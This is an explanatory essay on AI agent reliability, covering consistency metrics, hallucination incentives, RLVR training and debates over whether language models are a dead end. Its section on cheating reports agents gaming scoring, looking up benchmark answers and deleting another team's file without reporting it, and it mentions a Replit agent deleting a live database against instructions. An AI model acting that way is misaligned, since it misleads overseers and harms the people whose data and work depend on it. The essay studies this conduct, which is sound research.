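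## Why does the same model succeed at one attempt and fail at another?

An agent given the same expense claim twice may complete it one time and fail the other. People also call a model unreliable when it fails after someone rewords a request, states something false with complete confidence, or does one task very well and a similar one badly. These faults have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

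### Two systems that both average 90%

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on average. Two other scores describe what happens over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

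A benchmark averages success rates over its tasks, so two systems can get the same score even if one fails at random on 10% of attempts at every task and the other always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth.

| Score | Fails at random | Always fails the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 0.9^8 = 43% | 90% |

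The system that fails at random suits a programmer with good tests, because a second attempt fixes nine failures out of ten. It is a poor choice for a job that runs unattended every night, since it will probably fail at least once in eight nights. Rerunning the other system never helps, but a firm that learns which tasks it can't do can give those to a person and leave the rest to the system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between models with equal accuracy.

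Real models are a mixture of the two, as GPT-5 was in METR's tests, and they can get even an easy question right on one attempt and wrong on another. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test of how many easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model, which isn't one of Google's, scored 92.4%. If each question came up ten times and failures were random, a model would need to be right 99.2% of the time to get that score.

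### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

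In practice, runs still differ. Computers round long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the last digit can determine which one the model picks. This might change one adjective in a chatbot's reply, but it might also lead an agent to type a different search query, open a different page and come back with a different answer.

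### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result in repeated runs. Robustness means continuing to work when requests are reworded, tools fail or data is rearranged. Predictability means that a model's stated confidence matches its success. Safety depends on how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

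The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 research questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task and made tools fail at random.

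For each task, they calculated consistency from the share of runs that succeeded, p:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the model succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Over many runs, the imaginary system that fails at random would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, while the one that always fails the same tasks would score 1.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. An update described on the team's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, added newer models and corrected the consistency formula, which in an earlier draft had given zero to every task with mixed results. The correction didn't change the overall finding, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than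 their predecessors. The team has not tested GPT-6 or any Claude Fable model, so its results stop at mid-2026.

Reliability does lag behind accuracy, but the overall reliability score exaggerates the lag. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and even the weakest agents score at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The highest accuracy is 76% of the way from the lowest score to a perfect one, while the highest reliability is 58% of the way.

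Consistency by itself can also mislead. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistent outcomes, and the least accurate scored nearly as high, 0.80, because an agent that almost always fails is also consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs.

The agents handled broken tools well, but rewording a request, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", could still make them less accurate. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the wording changed, but several lost much more on GAIA. An airline task allows only a few sensible actions, however the customer phrases it. In an open-ended search, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to different pages, and each later step builds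 on that choice.

Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks can do this by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't help a user decide which results to check. On GAIA, the models have not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse.

### Why models guess

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes such errors likely and that later training does little to discourage them.

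Pretraining teaches a model the patterns in its text. Spelling has patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Birthdays have none, and someone who has never come across a person's birthday can't work it out. The paper connects this to a simpler problem, in which a model only has to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this problem come from the training text and half are random errors. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and the paper proves that:

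error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two corrections

One correction is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the text well, which pretraining encourages. For facts without a pattern, the share a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

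The birthday result comes from an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no notion of truth. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors. Its theorem doesn't imply that a finished product must give false answers, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong.

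Developers could therefore train a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

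They propose that each question should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, and a model that is right with probability p can expect:

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

Under this scoring, a guess gains points on average only when its chance of being right is above 90%. A guess with a 10% chance would lose eight points on average. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for the same reason. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper has no experiment showing how much such scoring would reduce false answers.

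### How often do current models answer falsely?

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, distinguishes wrong answers from refusals to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a false answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes rates for five models.

| Model | Answered falsely | Admitted not knowing |
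|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 72% |

All five large language models are built in broadly the same way, so the method alone can't explain such a wide range. How a developer trains a model to handle questions it can't answer seems to matter a lot.

By November one model's rate was far below all of these. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the test and says this was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is defined as it was in June and the model got exactly 45 of every 100 questions right, it answered about two falsely and declined 53. If the rate is a share of all questions, it answered about four falsely and declined 51. Voss's article is a secondary report,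 and the June figures may come from an earlier version of the test, so the fall from 28% is not a reliable measure of progress.

Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy in its announcement *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But accuracy counts only correct answers, so a model that often guesses can still rank high.

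### Agents that cheat

An agent can also do worse than guess, by making an unfinished task look finished. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a flaw in how someone scores or specifies the task. The safety startup Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also uses figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

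| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. It warns that cheating can inflate test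 scores and mislead users when success is hard to verify.

The Princeton researchers report that agents in their own study often went straight to a website that held GAIA's answers, so the team had to block such sites.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, because a shortcut that passes the automatic check earns the same reward as honest work. But OpenAI and Anthropic also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and their models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Cheating therefore seems to depend much more on a developer's particular training and checks than on reinforcement learning itself. The 25 scenarios can't cover everything an agent might do at work, though, and even a rate of 0.8% would mean eight cases in every 1,000 runs.

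### Strong at one task, weak at a similar one

Some of this unevenness comes from how text enters the model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered two or three, although there is only one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company trained differently, to reason before answering, spelled the word out in its reasoning and counted correctly.

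Other gaps are harder to explain or fix. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models, and Princeton researchers found that an agent's reliability in customer service was a poor predictor of its reliability on open-ended research. Kalai and colleagues, like Marcus in 2018, say that one cause of errors is questions that differ from the training examples. But outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so a user can rarely tell in advance whether a task resembles those examples.

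This makes it hard to judge a model from a sample of its work. An employer who sees an accountant handle one tax return well can reasonably expect the next one to go well too. But even a top benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will do its next task well, as Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work showed.

The critics' claim about uneven reliability holds in a weaker form. The best models now cheat rarely, and at least one seldom gives false answers on a hard test of facts. The evidence is much less encouraging on whether models can get the same result twice, cope with new wording and recognise failures, though it doesn't cover the newest models.

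### Can checking and repetition make up for it?

Defenders of language models reply that people are inconsistent too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that students guess in exams and bluff in essays, but add that people learn outside school to admit uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks five times, so there is no human score to compare with the models'. The defence is fair against anyone who expects perfection. But organisations cope with unreliable people partly by having someone else check the work, which helps because two people tend to make different mistakes. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

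Repetition works well against random failures. If a system fails at random on 10% of attempts, the majority answer from three attempts will be right 97% of the time. If it always fails the same tenth of tasks, the majority answer will still be right only 90% of the time.

A user who can check results can keep the one good result out of several, but rerunning a task until something passes can increase undetected errors when the check is imperfect. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of the time, one at random and the other always on the same tasks. The check catches 80% of bad results, and the user allows up to eight attempts. The system that fails at random leaves an undetected error on about 2% of tasks. The other system produces only bad results on the tasks it can't do, and the chance that the check catches all eight is 0.8^8, or 17%. The remaining 83% of those tasks end with a bad result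 that passed, which is about 8% of all tasks, compared with 2% after a single attempt.

How much time a model saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, the model gets it right 90% of the time, and the person redoes the failures. If checking takes 5 minutes, the person spends an average of 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes per job. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 minutes, and the model saves only 4 minutes per job.

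Code is among the easiest outputs to check, because tests run in seconds and a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does any harm. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults. Checking whether a court case exists is also easy, but people have to remember to do it. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 cases that didn't exist.

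Checking is hard when the user lacks the knowledge to judge the result, and slow when judging it means redoing the work. A New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, and an owner would have had to know the law already to spot the error. When an action can't be undone, checking afterwards is too late. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. In the airline tests, the most common violations involved wrong charges and refunds, which a company may not discover until a customer complains or an auditor reviews the accounts.

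## Why did these limits last when those in mathematics fell?

Easy checks are even more useful for training a model than for using a finished one. If a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, a developer can let a model attempt the same problem thousands of times and train it on the successful attempts. Models became good at mathematics and programming largely this way, and most of the remaining limits concern work that a model can't practise like this.

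In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A month later AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and Retraction Watch reported that the company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them.

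### How a model learns from checked answers

Take a simple problem: what do the first 50 odd numbers add up to? The answer is 2,500. Any current model knows this, but suppose that a model fresh from pretraining gets it right a quarter of the time. One round of RLVR, using the GRPO algorithm, would go like this:

1. The model writes eight separate solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Two reach 2,500. Three stop one number too early, at 97, and get 2,401. Three go one number too far, to 101, and get 2,601.
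2. A program compares each final answer with 2,500. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that every token in the successful solutions becomes a little more likely, and every token in the failed ones a little less likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

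advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Each rare success therefore counts three times as much as each common failure when the weights are updated.

Nobody shows the model a correct method. If it counted the terms before adding them in both successful solutions, it becomes slightly more likely to do so next time. Over millions of attempts at different problems, training strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as trying a small case first or going back after a contradiction. This training is crude, because a pointless detour in a successful solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

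The number of attempts matters because the model learns nothing from a group in which every solution fails. All the rewards equal the average, so all the advantages are zero. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 1 − 0.99^8 = 7.7% chance of containing a success, while a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains one. Developers can use groups that large when an attempt requires only computing time. They overcame the limits in mathematics without making models learn much more from each attempt.

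The same arithmetic may be one reason reliability has lagged. When a model succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain only successes, and it learns nothing from those groups either, so removing the last few failures takes a lot of computing power. Mathematicians can also tolerate failures that an employer can't. OpenAI's model made no progress on roughly nine out of ten problems, which did no harm, but an agent that failed on nine out of ten expense claims would be useless.

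Grading only the final answer can give full marks to a guess. A model asked to add the first 50 odd numbers could extrapolate from 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² to 50² = 2,500 without working out why the pattern holds. Open research problems can't be graded this way because they have no answer key.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, deals with both difficulties. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The problem becomes a general statement, that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every whole number n, and the model has to supply a proof:

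- **Starting case:** when n is 0 there is nothing to add, and 0² = 0.
- **Next step:** if the first n odd numbers add up to n², the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

If the model wrote 2n − 1 for the next odd number, the two sides would no longer match, and Lean would reject the proof and report where it failed, without a mathematician having to read it. But Lean can't check whether the statement is the one somebody meant to prove, or whether it was worth proving.

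In programming, automatic tests do the same job less strictly. A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to change. This fits the results of SlopCodeBench, where the newest models had barely improved at writing code they could build on later. Unless the tests include later changes, a model gets no extra reward for preparing for them.

### An easy check isn't enough

Karpathy argued in November 2025 that the best guide to which tasks AI will learn is how much it can practise them. He said a task must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt.

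Patel calls the automatic score "verifiability". In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, each in an identical copy of the situation. This is mostly a restatement of Karpathy's first two conditions, but it adds that the situations must be identical. If a thousand agents start from the same code and three succeed, the reason must lie in what those three did, whereas if a thousand salespeople visit different customers, some may succeed because of the customers they visited.

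Patel's test case is computer use, the operation of ordinary websites and applications. The results are easy to check, for example by seeing whether an agent ordered the right item. If a checkable reward were enough, computer use should have improved as quickly as programming, but Patel found that its progress had been much slower. He argues that a developer can copy a software project a thousand times but can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block the bots. Each successful attempt would also place a real order.

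Developers can build copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications instead, though Patel calls this slow, labour-intensive work. He expects computer use to improve quickly once models program well enough to build accurate copies themselves. Rebuilding a complex application would also be good programming practice for the models.

Patel acknowledges other reasons for slow progress. Pretraining data includes much less good material combining pictures and text than plain text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of the context window. These could explain why an agent misreads a screen, but not why it forgets a written instruction.

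Patel's premise is now partly out of date. The best result on OSWorld 2.0's office workflows has since more than doubled between two Claude models released about a month apart. Those tests run on working copies of everyday services, so such copies can clearly be built. Patel predicted that better copies would bring a jump like this, but the companies don't publish what they train on, so it might have another cause.

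The remaining mistakes fit his explanation less neatly. The agents could usually click the right button, but they missed emails that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. A copied checkout page gives no practice at noticing new emails or asking questions. For that, the copy would need a manager who changes the instructions halfway through and a user who can answer questions, both behaving like real people.

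### Six kinds of work compared

According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. If he is right, language models should have improved first at work that is easy to verify.

| Work | Resettable | Efficient | Rewardable | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes, strictly | Models solve famous open problems |
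| Coding | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but tests miss poor design | The best models do 27-hour checkable tasks half the time |
| Computer use | Only in copies | Only in copies | Usually | Under half of long office workflows, but rising fast |
| Robot handling | In simulation, or when a person resets the room | Only in simulation | Sometimes | Good at familiar jobs, poor with plugs, screws and pegs |
| Running a business | No | No | Yes, but after months | Claude's office shop has mostly stopped losing money |
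| Learning one workplace | No | No | Rarely | Saved notes help a little, with no steady gain over months |

The order is right, but it would be more impressive if someone had filled in the first four columns in 2023, because it is easy to find conditions that fit known results. The three conditions also tend to be met or missed together, so we can't tell from six rows which matters most.

Comparisons within a field are better evidence, because more of the other factors stay the same. Robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects well, and developers can simulate walking much more accurately than handling objects. Two of Epoch AI's tests show a similar contrast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than nine in ten games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty, although half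 a year earlier they could hardly beat it. The same issue covers a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch's answer to whether AI could take over that work was "not yet". Players can restart Slay the Spire at will and always find out whether they won. The models could therefore have practised the game, although nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

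Running a business is the clearest case of work that has an obvious score but can't be practised. A thousand one-year attempts would require a thousand years of trading in total, and conditions would change between attempts because customers remember and competitors react. Patel makes the same point about winning court cases, trading profitably for a day and helping a candidate win an election. A developer can simulate a shop, as *Vending-Bench* does, but the simulated customers do only what a programmer thought of.

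False answers and inconsistency don't fit the table well. A developer can ask a model the same factual question a thousand times and mark the answers for almost nothing, so by Karpathy's conditions models should have stopped giving false answers long ago. Yet in June, on most of the questions they couldn't get right, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Karpathy's conditions describe what a developer can train cheaply, but a company may choose to reward something else.

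### METR's tests of judgment

Some work can be attempted a thousand times an hour but can't be scored automatically. One example is designing good tests for AI models, which was part of METR's November update. Models proposed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

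*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows what scoring an argument involves. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and decision theory. They were interested in questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method of settling them, but on which people can make progress by arguing. They call these questions conceptual, and give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question that isn't. People with expertise in the subjects rated each critique from 0 to 1 on points such as whether its claims were correct and how central its target was, and then gave it an overall score.

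One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique points out that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since "all her beliefs" includes her beliefs about what people ought to do. The raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

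Cooper and colleagues compared models on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model's loss is zero if it ranks a pair in the same order as the main rater. Otherwise, its loss is the difference between her two scores, so it loses a full point for reversing the two critiques above but only 0.05 for reversing two that she scored at 0.30 and 0.35. Random ranking had an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model, had an average loss of 0.080, slightly less than half as much.

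These models are now out of date, but METR (2026) still included the dataset among five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. But one person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the critiques, so a model scores well partly by sharing her taste. Long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model could also gain points by recognising their style.

Those faults would matter more if a developer used the ratings for training. Judgment is also hard to train because rating is slow. A model can produce an attempt at almost no cost, but a person takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short text. At ten minutes each, rating 1,000 attempts at one problem would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A developer can train a second model to imitate the raters, but the first model might then learn to write in the style that the second one rates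 highly.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models have nevertheless improved on hard-to-score tasks as well as on programming. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, or the two results would contradict each other. One step up a verbal scale also can't be compared with a time horizon that grows about tenfold in a year. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

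METR found a similar divide inside AI companies. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security holes and making programs faster. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, acting without detection and anticipating an opponent. Ease of verification may not fully explain the gap. A developer could quite easily score how well an agent avoids detection, but a company worried about safety has little desire to train that skill.

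### How well do the rival explanations fit?

LeCun's explanation, the lack of a world model that predicts the results of actions, works best for robots. It could also explain some mistakes on long computer tasks, such as when an agent filled its own disk despite having information about how much space was left.

But the same kind of network later solved problems that critics had thought beyond it. GPT-6 Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behaved and used fewer moves than people, which is hard to do without some way of predicting a game's next state. LeCun can reply that the grid of coloured cells in these games is a very small world. Still, his explanation does little to account for uneven reliability. Models with broadly the same architecture differ enormously in how often they give false answers, so the architecture can't be the main cause of the difference.

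Sutton blames learning by imitation, without feedback on the model's own actions. His account fits the lack of learning after release better than it fits the other limits, because a deployed model does not change when its action turns out badly.

Sutton's argument has become less accurate as an account of training, because in RLVR a model acts and its weights change according to what happened. He treats mathematics as a special case, which brings him close to Karpathy and Patel, since it implies that experience is easy to get in mathematics and hard to get elsewhere. But his explanation makes it harder to understand why language models need so much data. Reinforcement learning from scratch is a purer form of learning from experience than anything in a language model, and it usually needs even more attempts.

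A shortage of data is a good explanation for robots' limits, because almost nobody had recorded hands at work until recently, and varied demonstrations have improved the results. It doesn't explain well why language models fail to learn on the job, since companies already have the data that would help but discard it. Patel points out that deployed models receive exactly the information they would need: what a firm is doing, what it wants from them and which mistakes they make there. He estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, and none of that work currently improves the models. Even where data is scarce, the shortage matters mainly because models need far more examples than a new employee would.

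Karpathy also stresses the laboratories' choices. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he attributes the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what OpenAI included in the training. He says users depend on what the companies include, and "if you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly". This is the best explanation of uneven reliability. It accounts for why models differ widely in how often they cheat or bluff, and why users can't tell in advance which tasks a model will do well. It also predicts that a fault can shrink quickly once a company decides to work on it.

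Priorities explain much less about the other limits, because companies and investors have for years wanted skilled robots and models that learn on the job. Douglas expected continual learning to be solved in 2026, which suggests that people were working on it. A company's priorities also depend partly on what it can train, since a manager with a fixed budget has good reason to spend it on tasks where a thousand attempts cost a few dollars.

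Moravec's explanation from evolution also fits robots well, and might help to explain why children need so few examples. But evolution shaped eyesight and walking too, and machines have become good at recognising objects and walking. Evolution did not prepare people to process expense claims, yet agents still fail more than half of long workflows there. We need a separate explanation for why a task that evolution made easy for people, such as picking up a match, is hard for machines.

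Patel's account covers more of the limits than any of these. A model learns so little from each attempt that it needs a huge number of them, which it can get only where the task is easy to copy, restart and score. If models learned as much from one attempt as people do, it would hardly matter that nobody can copy a firm a thousand times. Slow learning in training therefore causes much of the trouble models have with robots, businesses and individual workplaces. The account leaves out why models learn so little from each attempt, which is the question LeCun and Sutton were trying to answer.

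### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

According to Patel, the large AI companies are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem despite mistakes and unclear instructions. Running a business can't be practised this way, but the model would learn to do it on the job, within its context window. To test the strongest version of this bet, Patel asks whether such a model could have advised Lyndon Johnson on winning his Texas Senate seat in 1948 better than Johnson's own judgment guided him, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002.

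The progress on METR's judgment tests is some evidence for the companies' view. Companies can't have marked millions of evaluation designs automatically, so the improvement in those designs must have come at least partly from something else. But a new model differs from an old one in many ways, including its size, its pretraining text and the human feedback it received, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the improvement. Winning 90% of Slay the Spire runs would be an impressive case of skills carrying over if the models had never practised the game, but if they had, it would be one more example of a grindable task.

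A training experiment provides more direct evidence. Froger and colleagues trained a small model on long sessions, and it also performed better in long sessions of software work, which it had not practised. The ability to manage a long history evidently carried over. However, both kinds of work were scored automatically, so the experiment provides no evidence about judgment.

Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models. The models in each pair were the same or closely related, but only one reasoned at length before answering. The reasoning version ranked critiques better in six pairs and worse in three, with one tie, and most of the differences were small compared with the margins of error. By then, long reasoning had greatly improved results in mathematics. The researchers' best guess was that companies had trained long reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the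 benefit didn't extend to conceptual questions. In Anthropic's robot tests, extra reasoning also made little difference to how well most models controlled an arm.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the companies' bet than it appears. In several pairs, both versions had the same weights, with reasoning switched on in one and off in the other. Any general improvement to those weights from practice at mathematics would have helped both versions, so it would not have shown up in the comparison. Reasoning models also took most of the top places in the overall ranking. A better test would train a copy of a model only on problems that can be scored automatically, then have people judge the original and the copy, without knowing which is which, on work that no program can score.

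Patel finds another hint in a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told him that a model may get worse at long contexts if the company trained it on shorter ones. Patel reasons that if skills don't carry over even from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office exercises to building a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. The drop in quality at unfamiliar context lengths could come from how the network represents position in a long text, which has little to do with whether it can plan.

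The companies' bet may not have to succeed completely. Patel thinks practice on checkable tasks only has to make an agent competent enough for people to give it real work. The agent could then learn from that work and gradually extend its skills to related tasks. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and, if the week went well, update its weights with what it learned. A user would give about 50 such grades a year, fewer than RLVR commonly uses on a single problem. The plan therefore depends on methods that learn more from each week, such as self-distillation, which learns from every token of the work, or on what Patel calls dreaming, in which the model builds its own simulation of the job and practises in it overnight. He considers dreaming much more speculative, because an office is far harder to simulate than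 a board game.

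## Do the surviving limits show that language models are the wrong path?

Patel and Sutton agree that released language models don't learn on the job. Patel expects developers to fix this by training them differently, whereas Sutton expects a new kind of system to make language models obsolete. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his startup, AMI Labs. The limits alone aren't enough to show that language models are a dead end.

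### From a limit to a dead end

Patel restates Sutton's reasoning in *thoughts on sutton*. Language models can't learn on the job, so AI needs a new architecture that can. Once it exists, nobody will need a separate training phase, and today's approach will be obsolete. In full, the inference looks like this:

1. Language models lack some ability, such as learning on the job.
2. General intelligence needs that ability.
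3. No further training of language models can supply it.
4. Therefore, general intelligence needs a different approach.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. But nearly all the evidence on the five limits is about what models lack today, and a test from June can't show what training will never achieve. Anyone who concluded from the first ARC-AGI-3 results in March 2026 that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within six months.

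Other limits have barely changed. Agents are still poor at writing code they can build on later, and no product has shown steady improvement over months of work. This makes it more plausible that language models are a dead end for those abilities, but developers may also not have found the right training yet.

A critic needs an argument about how language models work to show that training can never supply an ability. LeCun made such an argument, that errors multiply, but it failed as a general argument because models can repair their errors. Byrnes's argument that frozen weights can't imitate years of learning is better, but developers can unfreeze the weights.

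### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's latest argument starts by comparing the data used to train a language model with the data a young child takes in through sight, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November. A typical language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second.

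- **Text:** 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes.
- **Sight:** 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

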